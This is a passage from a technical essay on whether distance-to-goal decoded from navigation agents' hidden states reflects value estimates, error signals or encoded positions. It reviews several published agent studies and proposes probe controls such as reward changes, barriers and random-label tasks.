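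*The dopamine circuit as a reward-taxis navigation system* (Karin and Alon, 2022) proposes that animals use a strategy of this last kind, much as bacteria move towards higher concentrations of a chemical. Dopamine is a chemical messenger in the brain that affects learning and movement. In the model, its level rises above a baseline while the logarithm of the expected reward is increasing, and the animal's speed is proportional to the dopamine level. The animal therefore speeds up when it heads towards places with more expected reward, slows down when it heads away from them, and spends more time near the peaks. The model reproduces recorded dopamine responses and the way animals divide their time between two sources of reward. Karin and Alon present the strategy as a complement to more goal-directed navigation.

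In an agent that steers like this, value acts as an error signal. The highest value in the maze is 1, so an agent three moves from the goal has a shortfall of 0.19. Differences in the shortfall determine the agent's moves, which reduce the shortfall. The target is the highest available value rather than a particular location, but the signal otherwise meets the conditions for an error term. The value reading and the error reading are then both correct, and the remaining disagreement is about whether the signal depends on the reward, as a value shortfall does, or only on the length of the remaining route.

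The agent's moves wouldn't reveal which signal it uses. Doubling the reward doubles all three values in the example, and going right is still best.

Differences in value can also train a policy that never compares values when it acts. In the hierarchical agents that Hyeon and colleagues studied, the policy that chooses individual moves learns from a fixed set of recordings, and training gives more weight to moves after which the value rose. After training, the policy maps the current state and an encoded goal to an action. Evidence that a policy was trained on value differences therefore does not show that it uses them to choose actions.

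### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different predictions for a *frozen probe*, which a researcher fits under one condition and applies to another without refitting. The table shows what should happen to the decoded distance under each reading. These predictions assume that the critic's estimate has adjusted to the change and that the agent still heads for the same goal, except where the goal loses its worth.

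| Change | Value reading | Error reading | Location reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger reward | Falls | No change | No change |
| Larger step penalty | Rises | No change | No change |
| Discount factor closer to 1, with no step penalty | Falls | No change | No change |
| Reward shaping | Shifts by an amount that depends on the potential | No change | No change |
| Barrier on the route | Rises | Rises for a path-distance error; no change for a straight-line error | No change |
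| Lower chance of reward | Rises | No change | No change |
| Sudden move of the agent | Jumps to match the new square | Jumps to match the new square | Jumps to match the new square |
| Goal loses its worth | Rises to its upper limit | Stops tracking the distance to that goal | No change |

Changing the discount factor γ is of limited use. The factor is part of the training algorithm, so changing it after training doesn't affect the agent. A researcher could train a second agent with a different γ, but its hidden state would be organised differently, so a probe trained on the first network would return meaningless numbers when applied to the second.

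Reward shaping raises the same difficulty, although comparing agents can still help. If the potential is the optimal value V*, an accurate value estimate contains no information about distance. If a newly fitted probe can still decode distance from such an agent, the information must come from something other than an accurate value estimate. Either an error term or encoded positions would explain the result.

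Suddenly moving the agent to another square doesn't separate the readings if the agent can see where it has landed, but it helps rule out the possibility that the probe tracks how long the episode has lasted. Agents usually get closer to the goal as time passes, so a signal that counts moves could look like a distance. That count would continue as before after the jump.

Lowering the chance that the goal gives its reward has the same effect on value as shrinking the reward. If the goal gives its reward only half the time, every value halves, which at γ = 0.9 adds 6.6 moves to a distance calculated from the value. Changing the chance that an individual move succeeds has a different effect, because it changes how many moves the agent needs.

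When the only goal becomes worthless, the value of every square falls to zero, so the best linear probe from the previous section, d̂ = 35.0 − 47.7·V, would return a distance of 35 on every square. The error reading makes no exact prediction here, because an agent has no error when it no longer wants to be anywhere.

The test is more informative if the agent has a second goal available. Suppose goal A is four moves away and goal B is nine, and the agent has always headed for A because it is closer and the rewards are equal. The agent then receives a signal that A is now worthless, and it heads for B. The value and error readings both predict a decoded distance of 9, while the location reading predicts that a probe fitted to the distance from A will still return 4. This version of the test can therefore show whether a decoded distance follows the agent's current goal, but it can't distinguish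 an error term from a value estimate.

### Changing the size of the reward

Doubling the reward separates the value reading from the other two because it changes every value and leaves every distance alone. With discounting and no step penalty, a probe that converts value to distance exactly shifts by

ln 2/ln γ

The shift is −6.6 moves at γ = 0.9 and −69 moves at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, and with a step penalty of 0.05 and an original reward of 1, it is −20 moves, because the extra reward of 1 equals 20 step penalties. Under the error and location readings, the shift is zero in all three cases.

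The change in reward can be small if γ is close to 1. Raising the reward by 10% shifts the decoded distance by 0.9 moves at γ = 0.9, but 9.5 moves at γ = 0.99.

When value is discounted, doubling the reward shifts a linear probe's output less evenly across distances. With the line d̂ = 35.0 − 47.7·V, the output falls by 31 moves at a distance of 5, by 6 at a distance of 20 and by 0.3 at a distance of 50. An experimenter who tested only distant squares would see almost no shift, even if the probe's output depended only on value.

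Several ordinary choices of method would hide the shift:

- Refitting the probe after the change removes it, because the new fit simply halves the weight on value.
- Scoring by correlation misses it. In the example with a step penalty, every output is 20 moves too low but the correlation between decoded and true distance is still perfect. For distances spread evenly from 1 to 20, R² without refitting would fall from 1 to about −11.
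- Fitting the probe to a mixture of reward sizes can also remove it. With a step penalty and no discounting, d = (R − V)/c. If the hidden state encodes the reward as well as the value, a linear probe can subtract one from the other and get the exact distance.

The agent must also be able to detect that the reward has changed. If a researcher doubles the reward at the goal without signaling the change, an agent whose training has ended will have the same hidden state as before on its first approach, so all three readings predict no shift. Further training would update the agent's value estimates, but it would also alter the rest of the network, and that alone could make the frozen probe fail.

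A better approach is to train the agent from the start with two kinds of goal, such as a red one with a reward of 1 and a blue one with a reward of 2. The researcher fits the probe to episodes with red goals and applies it to episodes with blue ones. The value head's output for a given square should be about twice as high when the goal is blue. If it isn't, the agent hasn't learned what the colours mean and the test can't distinguish the readings.

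A probe fitted only to red goals was not trained to ignore colour, so colour itself could affect its output. Testing a third colour that also gives a reward of 1 shows how large this effect is. If colour adds a constant to the probe's output, the effect is the same in every square, whereas the shift caused by a change in reward shrinks with distance if a linear probe reads discounted value. Without discounting, a cued doubling of the step penalty doubles the distance decoded by a probe that reads value, so 5 becomes 10 and 20 becomes 40.

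A shift smaller than the value reading predicts would suggest that the probe combines value with other information. A shift of zero would show that the probe doesn't rely on the full value estimate, but it could still rely on another part of the critic's computation. For example, the network might first compute γ^(d−1), which doesn't depend on the reward, and multiply it by the reward in a later layer. A probe on the earlier layer would then decode a distance that exists only because of critic training, yet show no shift in the reward test.

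Signals based on relative changes in value would also stay the same. In Karin and Alon's model, multiplying all expected rewards by a constant leaves the dopamine response unchanged once the system has adapted. Such a signal could guide an agent by value without being sensitive to the size of the reward. But it could hardly account for a decoded distance in the simplest discounted task. Every move along a shortest route multiplies the value by 1/γ, so the relative change is the same at every distance from the goal.

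### Adding a barrier

Suppose the goal is five squares to the right of the agent, and a new wall forces the agent to go five rows up, five columns across and five rows down. The path grows from 5 moves to 15, but the straight-line distance is still 5.

A rise in the decoded distance to 15 would rule out a straight-line error and a probe that combines two encoded positions, but it wouldn't distinguish value from a path-based error. At γ = 0.9, the agent's value falls from 0.656 to 0.229 once the critic has learned about the detour, and the inverted formula converts 0.229 to 15 moves. A decoded distance that accounts for walls therefore doesn't by itself show that the agent plans a route to its goal, because an accurate value estimate also accounts for them.

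If the decoded distance stays at 5, there are also two explanations. The signal may follow the straight line, or it may be the estimate of a critic that hasn't yet relearned. To tell these apart, the test should begin with a square where the straight-line and path distances already differ. Suppose a wall forces a detour of two rows, making the path 9 moves, and the experimenter then extends the wall to make it 15. An updated path-based signal would then give 15, a straight-line signal 5, and an outdated value estimate 9.

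The outdated estimate should then change gradually. If each visit to the square moves the critic's estimate a tenth of the way towards the correct value, the decoded distance is about 12.5 after ten visits and approaches 15 after many more. An agent that plans with a map could instead update its path distance as soon as it sees the wall.

However, the speed of the change is not conclusive. A critic trained on many mazes may lower its estimate as soon as the wall appears in the agent's camera image, while a planner with an outdated map would adjust slowly.

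The agent's behaviour also provides some evidence. During the first five moves of the 15-move route, the straight-line distance to the goal rises from 5 to about 7.1. An agent that had to reduce this distance with every move would get stuck at the wall, so if the agent completes the detour, the straight-line distance to the goal can't be the error it reduces at each step. The agent could still steer in straight lines towards intermediate points, such as the end of the wall. The error would then be the distance to the current intermediate point, and a probe fitted to the distance to the final goal would be fitted to the wrong quantity. On every move of the detour, the path distance falls and the value rises, so the behaviour is consistent with either one guiding the agent.

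### Matching value across distances

The clearest comparison is between situations with equal value but different distances to the goal. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at a distance of 5 and a reward of 2.09 at a distance of 12 are both worth about 0.656. A frozen probe that reads only value must return the same number for both. If the decoded distance reflects an error term or encoded positions, the probe should return 5 and 12.

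Testing both distances with both rewards makes the result harder to explain away. With the reward of 1, an exact probe returns 5 and 12 whether it reads value or distance, so these results show whether the probe works. To show which quantity it reads, the test needs the reward of 2.09, where a probe that reads value returns −2 and 5 and a probe that reads distance still returns 5 and 12.

Matching values across distances is easy for some agents and impractical for others. At γ = 0.99, giving every distance from 1 to 50 the same value requires the largest reward to be only 1.6 times the smallest. At γ = 0.9, the ratio is about 175, and an agent may not learn to estimate such different rewards equally well. An undiscounted agent with a step penalty of 0.05 needs only another 0.05 of reward for each extra move, so a reward of 1.35 at a distance of 12 matches a reward of 1 at a distance of 5.

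The same method works with a barrier. If a wall lengthens the path from 5 moves to 15 and the reward rises from 1 to 2.87, the value at γ = 0.9 stays at 0.656. The agent's square and its straight-line distance to the goal also stay the same. If the decoded distance rises to 15, neither the value estimate nor a fixed combination of the two positions can explain the change. The natural explanation is a representation of the route's length, though the policy might not use it.

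A straight-line error is harder to identify. In an open grid, the decoded distance can be the same in every square and for every reward whether the network subtracts its position from the goal's or only encodes both positions. Cueing the agent to ignore one goal and pursue another may distinguish the two networks, unless the one that only encodes positions also encodes which goal it is pursuing. If cueing doesn't distinguish them, the researcher has to change the decoded quantity inside the network and check whether the agent moves differently.

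## Studies that decode distance from trained navigation agents

Between 2016 and 2022, several groups recorded the activity of trained navigation agents and fitted probes to it. Mirowski and colleagues decoded only their agents' positions, but also plotted value estimates. In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents*, Banino, Barry and colleagues (2018) decoded the straight-line distance to the goal from an agent with an artificial version of part of the brain's navigation system. In *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018) decoded distance from an agent called MERLIN, which stores what it observes in a large memory. In *What do navigation agents learn about their environment?*, Dwivedi, Roig and colleagues (2022) probed agents in simulated rooms. In each case, the agent's value estimate depended on some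 or all of the activity that the probe used.

| Study | What the probe predicted | Activity it used | Did the value estimate use this activity? | Control for value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirowski and colleagues | The agent's position | Top layer of the network (usually recurrent) | Yes, through a linear layer | No distance probe |
| Banino and colleagues | Straight-line distance and direction to the goal | Recurrent layer that feeds the policy | Yes, through a linear layer | None described |
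| Wayne and colleagues | Distance and angle to the goal | Compressed observation, recurrent state and memory contents | In part: it used the compressed observation | None described |
| Dwivedi and colleagues | Distance and orientation to the target | Recurrent layer | Yes, through a linear layer | Value is not among the quantities listed for probing |

### The grid-cell agent

Mammals' brains contain *grid cells*, neurons that each fire at many places arranged in a regular hexagonal pattern, with spacing that differs between cells. According to one theory, an animal can work out the direction and distance from one place to another by comparing the grid-cell activity for the two places. Banino and colleagues wanted to know whether an artificial agent could navigate this way.

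A recurrent network, which carries activity over from one step to the next, was first trained to track its position from its own movements. Its training targets were the correct position and heading at every step. About a quarter of the units in one layer came to resemble grid cells.

Banino and colleagues then built a network of this kind into an actor-critic agent. A second recurrent network, with 256 units, chooses the agent's moves. Its inputs are a processed camera image, the latest reward, the previous action, the current activity of the grid layer, and the *goal grid code*, a stored copy of the grid layer's activity from the agent's last visit to the goal. The 256 units feed two output layers. One produces probabilities for six actions, and the other, a single linear unit, is the value head. They call the second network the "policy LSTM", but note that it also outputs the value estimate.

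The simplest task took place in a square arena 2.5 metres across, with no walls inside it and an unmarked goal whose location changed between 90-second episodes. Each time the agent reached the goal, it earned 10 points, reappeared at a random place and had to find its way back. The grid-cell agent averaged 289 points per episode, or about 29 visits to the goal. A comparison agent averaged 238 points. Instead of the grid code, it received the activity of simulated *place cells*, each of which responds to a single area of the arena.

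Banino and colleagues then recorded the 256 units over 200 episodes and fitted a ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. They tested it at four moments soon after the agent had first found the goal and reappeared elsewhere. They left out the first eight steps, to give the agent time to work out where it was, and sampled the next twelve. They expected a direct calculation of the goal's distance and direction to be most useful at this stage, because the agent may know where the goal is but hasn't yet learned the best route. They fitted the regression to later steps.

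The correlation between decoded and true distance was 0.17 higher in the grid-cell agent than in the place-cell agent (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.24). For compass direction to the goal, the correlation was 0.22 higher (0.18 to 0.26).

All the recordings came from about the same number of steps after the agent reappeared, so a count of elapsed steps can hardly explain why the distance to the goal could be decoded.

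The agent's value estimate could explain the decoded distance. The value head outputs a weighted sum of the same 256 activities that the probe reads, plus a constant, and the ridge regression can use the same weights. The probe can therefore decode distance at least as well as a straight-line fit from the value estimate, apart from the effects of the ridge penalty and sampling.

In this arena, a linear fit between value and distance to the goal should be very good. An episode lasts 5,400 simulator steps and the agent repeats each action four times, so it makes 1,350 choices. With 29 visits, it needed about 47 choices per visit, including its first search. The discount factor was 0.99. If it applies once per choice, a reward 47 choices away is worth 63% as much as a reward one choice away, and value falls almost linearly in between. The real relationship would be looser, because the agent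 has to turn and accelerate and doesn't always take the shortest route. But with no walls in the way, the straight-line distance is also the path distance, so a good critic's value estimate would track both.

A value estimate can't explain the decoded direction, because it doesn't indicate which way the goal lies. The network may therefore represent direction for steering, while the decoded distance may come from the critic's value estimate.

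A simple control would have measured how well the value head's output predicts distance and how much the probe improves on that prediction. Neither the Methods nor the supplementary methods describe such a control. Every visit to the goal also earned the same 10 points, so the rewards did not help separate value from distance.

### A value map that follows the straight line

Banino and colleagues examined the value estimate in a different maze, which had several rooms and doors that opened or closed at random each time the agent reached the goal. They trained the agent in one size of maze, tested it in a larger one and plotted its value estimates as a heat map. In the caption, they write that the value function "clearly approximates Euclidean distance to goal".

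This is direct but limited evidence that the critic's estimate in a grid-cell agent can look like the quantity the probes decoded. The caption describes one example map and gives no measure of fit, and Banino and colleagues didn't report decoding distance in that maze.

Random doors could explain why value would follow straight-line distance through walls, even though the agent has to walk around them. Suppose the goal is in a room with one door on the left and one on the right, and exactly one is open, with equal probability. From a square on the left, the goal is 5 moves away if the left door is open and 15 if the right one is. With γ at 0.99 and a reward of 1, the value is 0.96 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. An agent that doesn't know which door is open should estimate the average, 0.91. By symmetry, the matching square on the right has the same average value. The two squares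 are equally far from the goal in a straight line, although at any moment one path is three times as long as the other. For squares five moves farther out on either side, the average drops to 0.87.

Once the agent sees which door is open, an accurate critic should give the two squares different values. If the agent hasn't seen the doors yet, or the critic's input retains no information about them, the critic will keep giving the average. If the heat map combined estimates from trips with different doors open, that would also smooth out the effect of the walls.

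The same reasoning applies to the "goal-driven" maze, where Banino and colleagues did decode distance. Its layout changes between episodes but stays the same within one. Soon after first reaching the goal, the agent has seen only part of the layout, so its best estimate of future reward is an average over the routes that might exist. That average should depend largely on the straight-line distance to the goal. Banino and colleagues tested the probes at this stage, when value and straight-line distance are hardest to tell apart.

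### Lesions, a false goal and new shortcuts

Banino and colleagues also tested whether the decoded quantities mattered for behaviour by comparing the probe's errors in each episode with how accurately the agent headed for the goal over the next few steps. They print the correlation as 0.22 for both distance and direction, but both confidence intervals are negative (−0.32 to −0.09 for distance and −0.38 to −0.15 for direction). A minus sign is probably missing, since they conclude that stronger codes go with more accurate homing.

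A correlation of this size accounts for about 5% of the variation, and errors about position are an obvious common cause. An agent that misjudges its position after reappearing will probably head the wrong way and estimate its future reward badly, and the distance decoded from it will probably be inaccurate. This would be true whether the value estimate or the distance guides its moves.

In another experiment, Banino and colleagues damaged the goal grid code. They trained a version of the agent with a random 20% of this code silenced, so that it would cope with some damage, and then silenced a quarter of the units. The agent averaged 126 points when these were the most grid-like units and 153 when they were chosen at random. The correlation between decoded and true distance was 0.38 with the grid-like units silenced and 0.45 with the random ones. Banino and colleagues reported a difference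 of 0.08, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.13.

Silencing the grid-like units lowered the agent's score to near the 123 points of an agent trained without a goal grid code. The agent evidently needs this code to return to the goal efficiently. But the critic and the actor use the same recurrent network, so damaging the network's input should also make the value estimate worse. Both the value reading and the error reading predict a drop in the probe's accuracy.

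A probe could also reach correlations of 0.38 or 0.45 if the hidden state encoded only the goal's position, because goals near the edge of the arena are farther from most places than goals in the middle. If the goals cover the arena evenly, the goal's position alone predicts distance with a correlation of about 0.58 when the agent starts in the central 1.5 metres, and about 0.34 when it can start anywhere.

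The most informative intervention replaced the goal grid code instead of damaging it. After the agent had reached the goal six times, the experimenters swapped in the code for another place it had visited. The agent went straight to that place and circled it, although there was no goal there.

This result shows that this agent's policy uses the stored goal position, which the location reading doesn't require. Since the agent can reach an arbitrary place from an arbitrary start, its network must somehow combine the two positions into a direction of travel. The result doesn't show that the network uses the distance between them, which the probe measures. The critic also received the false code and would presumably have predicted reward at the false goal. Banino and colleagues report neither the value estimate nor the decoded distance during this test.

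Their shortcut experiments suggest something similar. In one maze, five corridors led towards the goal, and four stayed closed until the agent reached it once. When all five opened, the grid-cell agent preferred the most direct one. It averaged 124 points, about twice as many as either comparison agent. In another maze, closed doors kept the agent from entering or seeing into the shortest corridor throughout training, but it used that corridor once the doors opened.

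A critic trained only on the lengths of routes the agent had taken couldn't give accurate values for a corridor the agent had never entered. It could give reasonable ones if its estimates varied with straight-line distance to the goal, and the heat map suggests that this agent's critic did work that way. The shortcuts are good evidence that the policy responds to the goal's direction, but they don't show whether the decoded distance reflects anything besides the critic's value estimate.

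### An agent with a critic and little decodable distance

One comparison counts against the view that decoded distance only reflects value. In the goal-driven maze, Banino and colleagues also tested an agent without grid cells or place cells. It had a value head on its recurrent network and was trained with the same actor-critic algorithm and discount factor. If training a critic were enough to make distance decodable, a probe should have worked on this agent too.

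Decoding worked much less well in the plain agent. Its correlation for distance was 0.57 lower than the grid-cell agent's (interval 0.50 to 0.63), and its correlation for direction was 0.66 lower. Because a correlation can't exceed 1, the plain agent's correlation for distance was at most about 0.43.

The plain agent was also much worse at the task. It averaged 137 points, compared with 347 for the grid-cell agent, so it needed about 99 action choices per visit instead of 39. If an agent wanders until it comes across the goal, the time to its next reward depends only weakly on its distance from the goal, so an accurate critic should give similar values in most places. If decoded distance only reflects the value estimate, a distance probe should therefore perform poorly on such an agent.

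Results from Mirowski and colleagues suggest that agents of this type wander. In a small maze with a randomly placed goal, their plain recurrent agent took 11.1 seconds to find the goal the first time and 9.2 seconds on later trips. In a large maze, it took 21.5 seconds the first time and 29.7 seconds on later trips. An improved agent went from 14.0 seconds to 7.1 seconds on later trips in the small maze. The plain agent seems to have made little use of having found the goal before, so its value estimate probably depended little on its distance to the goal.

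However, performance may not explain the whole gap in distance correlation. In the goal-driven maze, the place-cell agent scored 259 points, 58% of the way from the plain agent's score to the grid-cell agent's. Its distance correlation was only 23% of the way, about 0.13 above the plain agent's and 0.44 below the grid-cell agent's. The place-cell agent had 82% of the grid-cell agent's score in the open arena and 75% in the maze, but the difference in correlation was more than twice as large in the maze (0.44 versus 0.17).

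The form of the input could explain this. Grid codes for two places may make it easier for a linear probe to extract the distance between them, however well the agent performs, which would favour the location reading. Alternatively, the place-cell agent's critic may have followed path distance more closely. Walls make path distance differ from straight-line distance in the goal-driven maze, and the probe was fitted to straight-line distance. A probe for path distance would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

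Comparing equally successful agents would also help. For example, the experimenters could have probed a grid-cell agent early in its training, when it scored about 137 points. If distance had already been easy to decode at that point, the plain agent's poor performance couldn't explain the difference in decoding between the two agents.

### Value estimates that rise on the way to the goal

Mirowski and colleagues plotted the rising value estimates of two agents, one in the I-shaped maze and the other in the small maze with a random goal. Each plot covers a single episode with many trips. The position probe and the value head both used the top recurrent layer, so a distance probe on that layer could have used the rising value estimate.

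In these mazes, goals were worth 10 points, strawberries 2 and apples 1. An accurate value estimate would therefore depend on nearby fruit as well as the distance to the goal. A distance probe that only reflected value should place the goal closer when there is fruit on the way. Mirowski and colleagues did not fit a distance probe, so they could not test this.

They also found that an agent's activity can depend more on the route than on the goal's position. They reduced the activity of two agents in the I-shaped maze to two dimensions and coloured each point by the goal's location. The plain recurrent agent's activity formed four clusters, one for each possible goal. In an agent with two recurrent layers, activity in the layer that controlled the policy formed two main clusters, each combining goals in diagonally opposite arms. The two goals in each pair require the same sequence of moves,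 such as going straight and then turning left twice. A probe on that layer might not reliably identify which of the two goals the agent was heading for, but it could still decode the remaining route length or the value, because these are the same for both.

### MERLIN

Wayne and colleagues built an agent with separate parts for prediction and action. Its predictor compresses each observation into 200 numbers, called the *state variable*, and stores them in memory. Training pushes the state variable to contain the information needed to reconstruct the observation and predict future reward. The policy reads the state variable and the memory, but the policy's training signal can't flow back into the predictor.

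Wayne and colleagues trained a separate decoder on the activity of MERLIN's predictor while the agent navigated a maze of up to seven rooms on a 15-by-15 grid. The decoder, a small neural network with 256 hidden units, sorted the goal's position relative to the agent into one of 22 distance ranges and 16 angles. It was much more accurate for MERLIN than for two standard actor-critic agents. Another decoder located the goal on the map with an average error of 1.67 squares, counted along the grid, and became more accurate as the agent made more visits.

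The policy's training signal was blocked from reaching this representation, so learning to choose good moves can't have shaped it directly. The distance information must have come from the inputs and from training to predict observations and reward. This counts against a strong version of the error reading, in which the network represents distance because the policy learned to compute it. The policy could still have learned to use distance information that was already there.

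A decoder with a hidden layer also leaves more explanations open than a linear probe. It can calculate a distance from two encoded positions, or recover one from a value estimate by undoing the curve that discounting produces. MERLIN's discount factor was 0.96, and it visited the goal about 24 times in 90 seconds, or once every 56 choices of action. A reward 56 choices away is worth only about a tenth of what it is worth next to the goal, so a straight line would fit the curve poorly.

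MERLIN's value estimate contained information about distance. It rose as the agent returned to the goal, even while the goal was out of view, and was more accurate during the approach than the estimates of the two comparison agents. Wayne and colleagues attribute this accuracy to the predictor using memory to estimate how near the goal is, which would make estimated proximity part of how the agent predicts reward.

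They also showed that predicting reward changed what the state variable contained. In normal training, the value estimate became sensitive to exactly the parts of the camera image that showed the goal object. This sensitivity didn't develop when they stopped the reward prediction from shaping the state variable. The value reading assumes a similar effect, in which critic training puts information about the goal into the hidden state.

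Another experiment by Wayne and colleagues could have tested more directly whether the decoded distance only reflects the value estimate. They trained six agents, varying the weight on reward prediction relative to the other predictions from 0.1 to 1,000. As the weight increased, the value estimate accounted for more of the variation in the state variable. If the decoded distance is a by-product of predicting reward, it should be hard to decode at the lowest weight and easier as the weight rises. They reported the agents' performance across these weights but not the accuracy of the distance decoder. Even with the decoder's accuracy, the comparison would need cautious interpretation, because performance fell sharply at the lowest and highest weights.

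The comparison between agents has the same weakness as the one in the grid-cell study. MERLIN reached the goal more than twice as often as the two standard agents, which averaged 11 visits each, and only MERLIN got faster on later visits. The standard agents apparently had little knowledge of where the goal was, so distance should be hard to decode from them under all three readings.

### Agents in simulated rooms

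Dwivedi and colleagues studied point-goal navigation, which the blind agents also learned, and object-goal navigation, both in simulated rooms. In the object-goal task, the agent must find a particular kind of object, and it succeeds if the object is visible and within one metre. In each agent, a recurrent layer of 512 units combines the camera image and the goal, then feeds linear layers for the policy and the value.

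Dwivedi and colleagues' probing method, iSEE, uses gradient-boosted trees, which predict a quantity by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees. Like MERLIN's decoder, these trees could convert a discounted value to a distance. The trees' predictions included the agent's distance and orientation relative to the target and to its starting point. For comparison, Dwivedi and colleagues also probed networks with the same design but an untrained recurrent layer.

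They recorded every agent along the same routes, which people had chosen in advance. Well-trained agents take similar, efficient routes, whereas the human routes deliberately included exploration, collisions and mistakes, which weakens the usual link between the distance left and the time since the start. Because the routes were already set, the agents weren't steering during the recordings, so the decoded distance couldn't have been controlling the movements that the probe was tested on.

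In the point-goal task, the agent receives its distance and direction to the target as an input at every step. A successful probe may only be recovering this input from the recurrent layer. Distance and direction together give the difference between the agent's position and the target's, so a policy could steer by this error without computing it. Dwivedi and colleagues found that information about the target was concentrated in about 5 of the 512 units in these agents, compared with about 50 in the object-goal agents.

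The object-goal agents are a better test because they have to infer distance from what they see. Unit 10 in one such agent responded to whether the target was visible. In one example, its output was negative when the target was straight ahead at about three metres and positive at about one metre. A signal for the target's nearness would change this way, but so would a value estimate, because the agent is about to succeed when it gets within a metre of a visible target.

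Dwivedi and colleagues also switched off some of the agents' units. Switching off 10% of the units had no effect on performance, but switching off certain critical units changed the agents' behaviour dramatically. Such a change shows that the policy depends on a unit, but the unit may respond to distance, visibility and expected reward together, in which case switching it off removes all three.

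## Controls that stop a probe from misleading

On the location reading, the hidden state encodes positions and the probe works out the distance from them. In a maze that never changes, the code for these positions needn't resemble coordinates. Suppose the goal is always in the top right corner of the five-by-five grid, and the hidden state has 25 units, each active only on its own square. A linear probe can weight each unit by its square's distance from the goal and get an R² of 1. It could fit any other numbers assigned to the squares equally well, even random ones.

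### A probe that always succeeds

In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how much different goal representations reveal about path distance, using agents that learn from fixed recordings to reach any goal in a simulated maze. In a large maze for a four-legged robot, a multilayer probe scored between 0.997 and 0.999 whether it received the goal as two raw coordinates, a fixed random projection or a learned representation. A bilinear probe, which uses weighted products of its inputs, even ranked a random 256-number projection above the raw coordinates. In a fixed maze, any representation that tells the goals apart contains complete distance information, so a strong enough probe gives them all nearly the same score.

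Sakib and colleagues used *min-plus decoding* instead, which involves no fitting. It works on goal representations that list the path distance to the goal from each of a set of landmarks in the maze. If φᵢ(g) is the entry for landmark aᵢ and goal g, the decoded distance from state s is

d̂(s, g) = minᵢ [d(aᵢ, s) + φᵢ(g)]

Suppose there are three landmarks. The maze map gives their distances from the agent as 4, 5 and 2 moves, and the goal representation gives their distances from the goal as 7, 3 and 10 moves. The routes through the landmarks are 11, 8 and 12 moves long, and the decoded distance is the shortest of these, 8. If the entries are correct, the decoded distance is never too short, because each sum is the length of a real route. It is exact when a landmark lies on a shortest route. With a landmark on every square, the decoded distance matched the true distance to within a millionth.

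Unlike the probe, min-plus decoding distinguishes good distance codes from bad ones. Sakib and colleagues measured how well the decoded distances ranked pairs of places. When they added strong noise to only the largest entries, the rank correlation stayed at 0.997 for the nearest quarter of pairs but fell from 1.00 to −0.41 for the farthest quarter. When they replaced every entry with a random number, the overall correlation was 0.004. A flexible probe could still learn distances from these random numbers, because each goal square keeps its own set of them.

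Agents also reached goals about as often with the random code (31.9% of the time) as with exact distances (30.0%) or learned ones (32.2%), so they apparently needed little more than the goal's identity. But when the policy and value networks read the goal code through an attention mechanism, success rose to 63.2% with exact distances and only to 36.1% with learned ones.

Min-plus decoding requires knowing which landmark each number refers to. The 256 units of a recurrent layer have no such labels, so the method can't replace the probes in most decoding studies. It also can't separate distance from value, because the two differ only in sign when the penalty is 1 per step and there is no discounting.

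### Random labels and smaller probes

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check on how much an ordinary probe can learn by itself. The probes in the paper predicted each word's part of speech from a language model's representations. In the *control task*, each distinct word is assigned a random part of speech, which stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising the one assigned to each word. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

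A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer barely improved accuracy on the real task, but it let the probe memorise almost any labelling.

In a maze, the researcher would give each square a fixed random number and train the probe to predict it. If the numbers changed at every time step, no probe could predict them on fresh recordings, and any distance probe would look good in comparison. In the example with 25 units, the probe learns the squares' random numbers as perfectly as their distances, which shows that its success with distance could come from memorizing a number for each square.

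For probes that predict numbers rather than categories, *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) uses the reduction in error:

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task)/(error on the control task)

A distance probe with a typical error of 0.5 moves and a control error of 2 moves would score 0.75.

Hewitt and Liang also tried to make probes more selective by limiting their capacity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points and barely lowered accuracy. Penalising large weights and using fewer training examples could also help. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular method at the time, did not reliably help. MERLIN's distance decoder has 256 hidden units, which is a lot by these standards, though the right number depends on the task.

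A high score on the control task can come from the representation rather than the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that reached 74.48% on random labels, although another test in the paper suggested that the probe learned little by itself. The paper suggests that the representation may help with the random task. This is likely in a maze, because a hidden state that separates the squares cleanly makes any labelling of them easy to learn. Low selectivity would then suggest that the network encodes position well, consistent with the location reading.

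High selectivity does not show that a network encodes distance itself, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* takes it as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. Value changes smoothly across the maze, as distance does, so a probe on a network that encodes only value will also predict distance much better than it predicts random numbers.

### Untrained networks, new mazes and known inputs

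An untrained network with the same design shows how much a probe can decode from the inputs and the architecture alone. To get this baseline for their blind agents, Wijmans and colleagues moved an agent with random weights along the trained agent's routes, then trained decoders to draw a floor plan from each agent's memory. The overlap with the true plan averaged 32.5% for the trained agent and 12.5% for the untrained one. That difference must come from training, but with a distance probe, a similar difference could come from training the critic to estimate value.

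This experiment tested both the agents and the decoders in houses they had not been trained on. A probe tested on new steps in an old maze can succeed by memorising a distance for each square, but those distances are useless in a new maze. Agents can memorise too. When Wijmans and colleagues trained an agent in a single house with fixed coordinates, it succeeded every time there and never in a new house. Testing in new mazes rules out memorisation, but the probe could still be reading a value estimate, because a good critic can also estimate value in a maze it hasn't seen.

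A probe on the blind agents may only recover their inputs, as with the point-goal agents Dwivedi and colleagues studied. At every step, the blind agents receive the goal's coordinates and their own position. They also receive the straight-line distance to the goal, capped at 0.5 metres, because without it they failed to learn when to stop. A researcher should fit one probe to the inputs and another to the hidden state, and report only how much better the second performs. Path distance is a better target because the inputs don't contain it.

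### Testing for distance beyond value

To separate distance from value, a researcher needs states where the two don't vary together. In the six invented states below, each move reduces the agent's reward by 0.1, there is no discounting, and a blue goal is worth slightly more than a red one.

| Goal | Reward | Distance d | Value V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1.0 | 2 | 0.8 |
| Red | 1.0 | 4 | 0.6 |
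| Red | 1.0 | 6 | 0.4 |
| Blue | 1.2 | 2 | 1.0 |
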